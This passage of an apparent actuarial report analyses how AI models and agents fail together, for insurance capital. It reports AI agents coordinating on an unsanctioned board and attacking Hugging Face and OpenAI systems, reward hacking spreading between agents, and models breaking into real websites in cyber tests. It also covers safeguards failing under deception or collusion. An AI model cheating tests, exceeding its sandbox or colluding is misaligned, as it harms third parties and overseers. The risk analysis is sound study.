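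Service outages are hard to compare across AI providers because each provider has its own rules for reporting incidents. The *LLM Providers Status Report* (2026) from IsDown, a company that monitors online services, covers incidents at nine AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in December 2025. IsDown cautions that a provider with more reported incidents may simply be more open. A correlation calculated from such logs would partly measure reporting habits. It also would not measure financial losses, because an hour without service costs a call centre far more than a hobbyist.

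### Seven hundred agents and one target

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. It meant the agents to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

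One internal research model drove most of the activity. The agents also shared a service for installing software, and many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so the failure was not confined to one set of weights.

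The board appeared on 8 July, and the attack ran from about 10 July until Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Agents had left one another messages as early as 12 May. In early July, their heavy use of the shared software service had knocked it out, and OpenAI's repair accidentally erased an earlier board, which the agents soon replaced. After the attack, they spent six more days breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. An insurer would have to decide whether to count all this as one event or several, and that choice would change any estimate of how often such events occur.

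The known harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or product availability, but it delayed some training runs. The financial cost is unknown.

The share of agents that failed depends on which agents one counts. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents on the message board but at most 3.5% of the whole fleet, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A capital model that treated the fleet as one pool would leave out how much contact with other agents mattered.

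Agents also achieved things together that Wijk and colleagues doubt even long-running agents could have managed alone. Adding up stand-alone charges, each based on what one isolated agent could do, would therefore understate the risk. The result was one large loss, mostly to one victim, so a developer's liability insurer would face a single big claim. A bad update to a chatbot, by contrast, could produce thousands of small claims.

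### How one agent's cheating spreads

The July attack involved a shared model, shared tasks and communication, so no one can tell from it how much each contributed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, isolated the effect of communication in 17 experiments. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade workarounds and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

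In the team experiments, agents could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether an automatic checker had accepted it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat get accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

At these rates, agents that were nearly independent can start to fail together. Suppose ten agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating in the first round, and the checker accepts every cheat. The chance that at least one agent cheats is 52%. If the whole team then behaves at the rates Vaid found, about half of all agents cheat in the second round, mostly in teams where nearly everyone cheats. The correlation between two teammates' cheating rises from 0 in the first round to about 0.8 in the second.

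In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no earlier cheating to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the checker would accept code that passed the visible tests. A company that copies one instruction into all its deployments could create a shared cause of failure in the same way.

Models differed widely in how readily they copied. For three OpenAI models, the table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

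| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. An insurer should hesitate to give it a better parameter on that basis, because Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

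Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the checker had accepted.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. It reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

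On a second problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions, which cover about four of the 12 networks. Cheating had spread widely among agents arranged the same way on the other problem, so part of the gap between 44% and 2% may come from the problem rather than the neighbours. The response multiplier in Nagaraj and Lee's model would therefore have to vary with the task as well as with the AI model.

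Most of the experiments used a single model, every task was a programming problem, and in most cases Vaid planted the first cheat. The experiments give good evidence that agents copy one another under these conditions, but they do not measure how often a first cheat would occur in a commercial fleet or how much loss it would cause.

### Four companies and one tester

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. All four companies used the same outside tester, Irregular, so these incidents are weaker evidence that models from different companies fail together than if each company had used a different tester.

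The models' task was to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario. Staff had given a fictional company a name that matched a real internet domain, and the test environment had unintended internet access. In a few runs, models attacked the real site. Irregular adds that the site lacked common protections and that most leading models could easily have broken into it.

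The known consequences varied:

- Anthropic found four incidents, involving four Claude models and seven runs of between 10 and 34 hours. One model downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.
- OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had broken into a real website. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data.
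- Meta's Muse Spark exploited a weakness at another company, according to Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.
- Google's Gemini entered three websites in May and stopped each time it recognised that the company was real, according to a Google executive quoted in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). It reportedly took no information, as Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, noted.

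The shared test could explain much of this pattern. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and identified its first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. That fits Irregular's estimate of fewer than one in 10,000. If each of the four companies had 50,000 such runs, and each run had an independent one in 23,500 chance of going wrong, there would be a 60% chance that all four had at least one incident. The number of runs is invented, but the example shows that four companies can appear on the list even if no model's failure makes another's more likely.

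Conditions alone cannot account for the differences in how the models behaved. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. In the original incidents, one Claude model stopped when it realised that its target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. These incidents cannot show whether similar training gave the four companies' models a common tendency to carry on.

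The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a separate set of tests under similar conditions. It deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. OpenAI reported that, of 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another company's. Without the number of runs for each model, that split is weak evidence of which is safer. The institute noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

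In one of the two OpenAI events, OpenAI's model used an access credential that the other company's agent had left exposed. One supplier's failure thus gave another supplier's model an opportunity to fail, which points to a link between companies that has nothing to do with training.

For an insurer, a faulty test environment is a shared cause of loss. If one contractor set up AI agents for four banks and gave them the same excessive permissions, the banks could suffer losses together even if they used different models. The incidents therefore give insurers more reason to ask who installs and configures the agents than to assume any particular correlation between models.

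The timing of the reports also makes the failures look closer together than they were. Companies disclosed them between late July and September, after the Hugging Face attack prompted closer checks, but one of Anthropic's incidents dated from January and the Gemini incident from May. Anthropic missed the January case in its first search and later scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding another of similar severity. A company that searched less thoroughly might report fewer incidents and appear to deserve a larger diversification credit.

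### CrowdStrike as a yardstick

Better loss figures exist for a shared failure in ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that disabled computers around the world. The update affected millions of Microsoft devices, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company*, and Gorelick (2024) described the disruption as lasting days.

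Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) put the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Parametrix, which sells cloud insurance, expected cyber policies to cover no more than 10–20% of that, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CrowdStrike offered customers credits worth about 1% of the Fortune 500 loss alone (about $60 million, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*).

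The CrowdStrike outage disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies, including every airline on the list, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Average losses ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Losses across the whole list were therefore far from comonotone, but an insurer that covered only airlines would have had almost no diversification against this event, however many it covered.

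The CrowdStrike outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance worldwide, according to an estimate by the broker Guy Carpenter in Insurance Insider US's *CrowdStrike industry loss estimated at $300mn-$1bn*. At that rate, fewer than five of every 500 insured companies would have been disrupted, compared with about 125 of the Fortune 500. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* concludes that insurers can manage such risks by spreading their business across sectors, service providers and company sizes. It also warns against modelling future cloud failures on this event alone, because CrowdStrike's software was deployed both on companies' own premises and through the cloud.

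A year after the CrowdStrike outage, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reported that people in the industry described the financial effect on insurers as negligible. This is weak evidence that diversification worked, because Parametrix attributed the low insured share of losses to policy limits and to the large initial losses that companies must bear before coverage begins. The affected companies therefore bore most of the damage. An AI insurer with similar terms could comfortably survive a shared failure even if the businesses it covers did not.

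Frequency is hard to estimate even from this well-documented event. The analytics firm CyberCube put the global insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion. According to Actuarial Post's *Over USD1bn estimated insured losses from CrowdStrike event*, that could make it the largest single loss in about 20 years of cyber insurance, though it falls far short of the extreme scenarios that insurers model. If one event of this size happens in 20 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for its frequency runs from once in about 790 years to once in 3.6 years, which is from well below Solvency II's 0.5% threshold to far above it. In the earlier example of a thousand deployments, VaR gave almost full diversification credit below that threshold and none above it.

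The AI record is even shorter. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so by December 2026 there were only three complete calendar years of data. The usual confidence interval for a correlation can't be calculated from three annual observations, because the formula divides by the square root of n − 3, where n is the number of observations. Monthly data would allow the calculation, but nearly all months would have no known shared failure, and most of the others would have no loss figure.

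## How far different AI models fail together, and what training contributes

A firm that splits its deployments between models from different companies would like to treat them as separate risks. The 2026 incidents at several companies cannot show whether the models' risks are separate, because all the companies used the same tester. Benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can ask every model the same questions and count how often the models fail together.

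### Measuring shared error

If two models each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong on 5.5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ:

Joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

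If both models have a 10% error rate, the first term is 1% and the second is 9% times ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the second model is wrong on 55% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were uncorrelated.

The correlation between two models' errors is harder to interpret when one model is more accurate than the other. If their error rates are 10% and 5%, both can fail on at most 5% of cases, so the correlation can't exceed about 0.69. At that maximum, the less accurate model fails in every case where the more accurate one does.

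This correlation treats two wrong answers as a match even if they differ. Other researchers take only the questions that both models get wrong and count how often the models choose the same wrong option. A four-option question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. With ten options, they would agree one time in nine.

Matching wrong answers are better evidence than correlated errors that two models have something in common. But the correlation is more useful for setting capital requirements, because two banks both lose money if their models overvalue the same house, even by different amounts.

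Accurate models also agree often simply because both are usually right, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this. They start from an existing measure that expresses agreement above chance as a share of the most it could be:

Adjusted similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each 90% accurate and make errors independently are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that figure rises to 91%. The adjusted similarity is then 9/18, or 0.5, because agreement has risen 9 percentage points out of the 18 that separate independent errors from full agreement. Goel and colleagues' version of this measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probability a model gives to every option instead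 of only its first choice.

### More accurate models share more of their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

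Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was also associated with more agreement, by 5.5 points on the first leaderboard, over twice the effect of a shared company, but only 1.4 points on the second. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable.

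Models from different companies can make nearly identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A buyer who used both to spread its risk would have had almost no protection against the errors in that test.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better, on one set of general examples and one about safety.

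| Models | Accuracy, general | Error correlation, general | Accuracy, safety | Error correlation, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

On the general examples, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Among all six leading models, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between two Gemini models. The sample had only 400 general examples, and the 95% confidence interval for the figure of 0.56 runs from 0.42 to 0.68.

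The newest models in these comparisons appear in *FinGREAT* (2026), a test that includes classifying 483 financial passages. At least one of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra got 43 passages wrong, and both got 27 of those wrong. Since the two were equally accurate, each made 35 errors, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.75. Independent models with the same error rates would have shared two or three errors.

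Choosing models from different families (a developer's series of related models) reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairing models across families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, joint error rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint error for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

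Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared failures than which company made the models. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and estimated how much structure two models' responses share by measuring how well they compress together, adjusting for length and the mix of characters. On all ten benchmarks, pairs with less shared structure had fewer wrong answers in common, even after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, averaging about −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Such a measure could be useful to an insurer because it requires only text samples, with no record of past failures.

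### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Models can look alike simply because some questions are hard for all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) revisited the kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, but let difficulty vary by question. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, the similarity between them almost disappeared, because any question those models all failed counted as hard. The similarity reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough adjustment for difficulty can account for any pattern of shared error. For the leaderboard they studied, they could not tell whether the models were independent or so similar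 that the method missed the similarity.

Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, which barely changed the average correlation between leading models on general examples, from 0.465 to 0.467. But they measured difficulty by the errors of small open models, which correlate at only 0.07 with the leading models' errors. The adjustment would therefore miss questions that are hard mainly for the leading models.

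The cause of shared errors, whether hard questions or similar training, matters to an insurer mainly for predicting how often models will fail together, because correlation caused by hard questions will change when customers bring a different mix of work.

Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem, because correct answers are marked wrong. Suppose two models make independent errors on 6% of two-option questions, and the key is wrong for 2% of them. The measured correlation will be about 0.21, even though the models share real errors only by chance. As models improve, errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and correlation. The safety examples have a related weakness, because an "error" there may be a defensible disagreement with the human labels.

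Mistakes in answer keys don't fully explain the errors that models share. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme answers. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible mistakes in the key, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. Errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between other models.

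The way errors are measured can also make them correlate. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose two forecasters give random, unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen 40% of the time. Subtracting the same outcomes from both sets of forecasts gives their errors a correlation of about 0.86. The figure of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the three models' forecasts are related. Stronger evidence is that all three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

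Shared errors also don't always lead to the same decision everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. About 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere if the rankings were random, compared with 75% if they were identical. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview, and some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* tested 50 models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but that rejection by all of them was rare. Rewording the prompt made even a single model's predictions vary somewhat. Two organizations that give the same model different instructions may therefore not make all the same mistakes.

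### When every model is wrong

Most of these studies compare models in pairs, but a capital rule for many suppliers also has to account for the chance that all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that pairwise correlations are not enough to determine that chance.

If three models each err 10% of the time and the errors of every pair have zero correlation, all three could be wrong together anywhere from 0% to 1% of the time. If the errors are fully independent, the rate is 0.1%. If these were yearly chances of failure, the possible rates would fall on both sides of Solvency II's 0.5% threshold.

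Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A Gaussian model fitted to the shared errors of every pair predicted that all 67 would be wrong on only 2.3%. This kind of prediction is exact for two models, but it underestimates shared failure by more as the number of models grows.

Chen's explanation is that some questions defeat every model at once. If a fraction π of questions does so, and each of m models errs independently on the rest with probability a, the chance that all are wrong is:

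All wrong = π + (1 − π) × aᵐ

As m grows, the second part vanishes and π remains. Nagaraj and Lee found the same kind of floor for deployments on one shared model, but here it applies to models from many companies. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it depends on 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval is 3.0% to 8.1%. Any incorrect answer keys among the 17 would inflate the estimate.

Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all models share. Among 130 graduate-level science questions with answer options, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. This is unsurprising, since 52 models guessing at random among four options would all miss only about one question in three million. After removing the options from 79 of the questions, Chen found ten that every model got wrong. Average accuracy also fell from 66% to 51%, so the questions had become harder as well as less open to lucky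 guesses. Much of the work companies give AI has no answer options, so multiple-choice leaderboards probably understate how often all models fail together.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was unanimously wrong on 5.1% of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Half of these joint mistakes came from overusing the verdict "contradiction". Models that get the same legal question wrong also tend to choose the same wrong answer, doing so 87% of the time on average in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

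### What training contributes

Developers train their models on much of the same public text. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), this is one reason buying models from different vendors is weak evidence that they will fail independently. Vendors also build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks, so they may overlook the same faults.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes errors caused by the data from errors caused by chance. Training again may remove an error that depends on random choices in training, such as the model's starting values. But if the data misrepresents a certain kind of case, most models trained on it will get that case wrong, and only more data will help. Models that two companies trained on the same misleading text could therefore have the same fault, even if the companies shared no code.

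The evidence that overlapping training text causes much of the measured correlation is mostly indirect. Spiro found that the models' biases across five subject areas resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared, and suggested that the models inherited them from human writing. Five areas are too few to establish this. None of the studies of shared errors compared leading models trained on entirely separate text, so nobody knows how much of the correlation would remain without the overlap.

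A common base model links two models more directly. Companies often fine-tune an existing model for their own product. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often. In one extreme case on the smaller leaderboard, two Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. One of them is an extension of the other's line that can also process images.

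Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a practice known as distillation. The student can copy its teacher's visible mistakes, and it may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could pass between models in the same way, through data that appeared harmless, so filtering the data for harmful content would not reliably stop it.

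Cloud and colleagues reported that the effect occurred only if teacher and student had the same base model, which would confine the danger to related products. Later experiments make that limit look less firm:

- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model told to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57–80% of answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.
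- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small OLMo models that differed in both their starting values and their training text.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) links the effect to directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a trait. These directions carried over between two OLMo variants but not between model families.

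A shared base model therefore seems to strengthen the effect, at least for number sequences, but may not be necessary. The effect itself is still in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so that explanation is hard to check for the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect. Nature Asia reports that the researchers themselves consider traits such as a favourite animal simplistic. Basing a capital charge on these experiments would be premature, but they give an insurer good reason to ask which models produced a product's training data.

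Similar reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer, could also make models more alike. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) found that models produce a narrower range of outputs than their training data contains. For example, they wrote only positive reviews of books that had received mixed reviews. Kim and colleagues note that this narrowing was worse in models trained on human feedback. But each model's answers could narrow without different companies' models converging on the same errors.

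Hossain and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning causes shared errors, using three small models. After 100 training steps on about 200 examples, the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, but the direction of the change depended on which models they included. These results don't support the hypothesis, but the experiment was too small to represent what leading developers do.

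### Safety methods with the same weaknesses

Developers use several techniques to keep models safe, in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) give an example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten independent safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%. Even a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten would make joint failure about 100 million times as likely as if the safeguards failed independently.

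Dung and Mai examined seven techniques. Three of them reward or correct a model's answers, and differ in who does the judging:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's ratings.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI that applies written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a supervisor less capable than the model it trains.

In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering is a way to find and alter the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that offers explanations and answers questions but does not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger model on the combined results.

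The table shows the conditions under which Dung and Mai see a real chance that each technique would fail. A question mark means they are unsure or their discussion and summary differ.

| Technique | Safety is costly | Abilities leap ahead | Early deception | AIs collude | Emergent misalignment | Answers are hard to judge | Safety training generalises badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | Fails | Fails | – | Fails | Fails | Fails |
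| RLAIF | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | ? | Fails | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | – | – | Fails | – | – | – | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | – | ? | ? | – | – | Fails |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training fail under the same five conditions, and the last two also fail if AI systems collude. These techniques fit most easily into how companies already train models. Two suppliers relying on them would have the same weaknesses even if they used separate data and staff. Adding RLAIF to RLHF would also provide much less protection than the number of techniques suggests.

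Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because both clearly fail only if the model generalises badly from its safety training. Nobody has shown that developers can combine them in a leading model. Scientist AI avoids that shared weakness, but Dung and Mai expect such systems to be less capable for the foreseeable future, so companies may not want to build them.

The table is based on reasoning rather than experiments, and it assigns no probabilities. It also does not show when failures would happen. If one company's model suddenly became far more capable, another company's model would not fail that day. But a public dataset that causes emergent misalignment could affect customers of several companies at once if they all used it for fine-tuning. Even then the harm would differ, since Domingues and colleagues found that the same kinds of data changed some models much more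 than others. An insurer therefore could not derive a correlation parameter from the plausible shared causes that Dung and Mai identified.

### From test errors to capital

A diversification credit depends on how often rare, severe failures happen at the same time, but benchmark errors are frequent and mostly harmless. A correlation between models' benchmark errors could therefore make the proper credit look too small or too large, depending on the kind of loss.

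Measuring shared failures on a test makes the diversification credit look too small for ordinary mistakes, because every model in a test answers the same question, while two businesses usually receive different requests. Suppose each business handles a million unrelated requests a year and its model gets 10% of them wrong. Each will have about 100,000 errors a year, give or take a few hundred. Even if both use the same model, a slightly bad year for one doesn't make one more likely for the other. Nearly all of the cost is therefore expected loss, and an insurer would need little capital to cover the variation.

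Capital becomes important when something raises the error rate or the cost of errors at many businesses in the same year, as a new method of attack could, or a change in the law that outdates the models' legal knowledge. Benchmarks usually hold such conditions fixed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that models from different vendors are exposed to the same poisoned training text and to tricks that work across models. Attackers look for inputs that cause failure, so the average correlation between models' errors on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed against several models.

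Several models can fail the same easy question. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) asked 18 models questions in groups of four similar prompts. In groups where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with an expected 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. A company that copied such a prompt into a popular template could spread the failure to customers of several AI suppliers.

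A measured correlation also provides almost no information about severe failures, because they are a small share of all errors. Suppose two models each err on 10% of requests with a correlation of about 0.5, and one error in 100 is severe. The overall correlation would be only about 0.01 higher if the models shared all their severe errors than if they shared none. The confidence interval that Hossain and colleagues report for leading models is more than 20 times as wide as that difference.

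Putting their figure of 0.56 into the square-root formula would therefore give a precise but misleading result. For three suppliers with charges of 100 each, it produces a total of 252 and a credit of 16%. A parameter near 0 and a credit of about 42% would be more appropriate if the losses came only from unrelated mistakes, while the suppliers should get no credit if the losses came mainly from one attack that worked on all three models.

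## What a second supplier is worth

A company that moves half its deployments to another firm's model expects some protection, and a capital rule would have to quantify it. Safety engineers already do something similar for spare valves, sensors and computers, reducing the credit for each spare to allow for causes that could disable it along with the original.

### The beta-factor model

The usual method is the beta-factor model, which Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, calls the most widely adopted approach in the nuclear, railway and process industries. It assumes that a fraction β of a unit's failures come from shared causes that disable every unit in the group. The rest strike each unit separately. If each of two units fails with probability p, then approximately:

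Both fail = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Suppose each unit fails 1% of the time and β is 0.1. Both units fail from shared causes 0.1% of the time and by coincidence another 0.008%, for a total of about 0.108%. The second unit therefore makes complete failure about nine times rarer. If the units were independent, both would fail 0.01% of the time, which is 100 times rarer than a single unit failing. A third unit would lower the rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%, because extra units can't reduce failures from shared causes.

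For rare failures, β nearly equals the correlation between two units' failures. Errors by leading AI models from different companies have an average correlation of 0.42. This is well above the values engineers normally assume for β, although it describes everyday errors.

Engineers may also assume too little shared failure. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested a β of 12% for shutdown valves and 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% for both in the industry's data handbook. For valves that fail 1% of the time, raising β from 5% to 12% more than doubles the chance that two fail together, from 0.059% to 0.128%. Some installations had no shared failures in certain equipment groups, while others had a great many.

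Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor that lets it reach several units. If sand wears out two similar valves in one pipe, the sand is the root cause, and the valves' similarity and position are the coupling. A filter removes the sand, while changing one valve's design or location can weaken the coupling. But when equipment varies, technicians get less practice on each type. Buying from a second AI supplier likewise acts only on the coupling, so it does not make bad updates rarer, and staff will know each model less well.

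### Scoring β with a checklist

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, gives a method for setting β without a record of past failures. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, count 37 questions covering eight kinds of defence, including physical separation, diversity, training and environmental testing. For example, an assessor might have to say whether the signal cables of redundant channels follow separate routes. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β. This ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the logic unit that makes the decisions, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry out those decisions.

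A checklist like this is appealing for AI because failure records are so short. But Govardhan Rao and colleagues found no explanation of where the standard's points came from. Hauge and colleagues add that an assessor usually has to improve several answers before β changes at all, and that the 10% ceiling may be too low for some sites. Govardhan Rao's later thesis makes the opposite complaint, that the method often gives a β that is too high and leads to unnecessary safety features. Hauge and colleagues' criticism is supported by counts of actual failures, so it deserves more weight, at least for oil and gas equipment. The thesis also found that day-to-day operation caused most shared failures in railway data, whereas the standard concentrates on design.

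A more basic limit of the checklist for AI is that the annex containing it deals with hardware-related failures, according to Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010*. Separate cables do not protect against a mistake in a program that runs in every channel.

### Identical software in a nuclear plant

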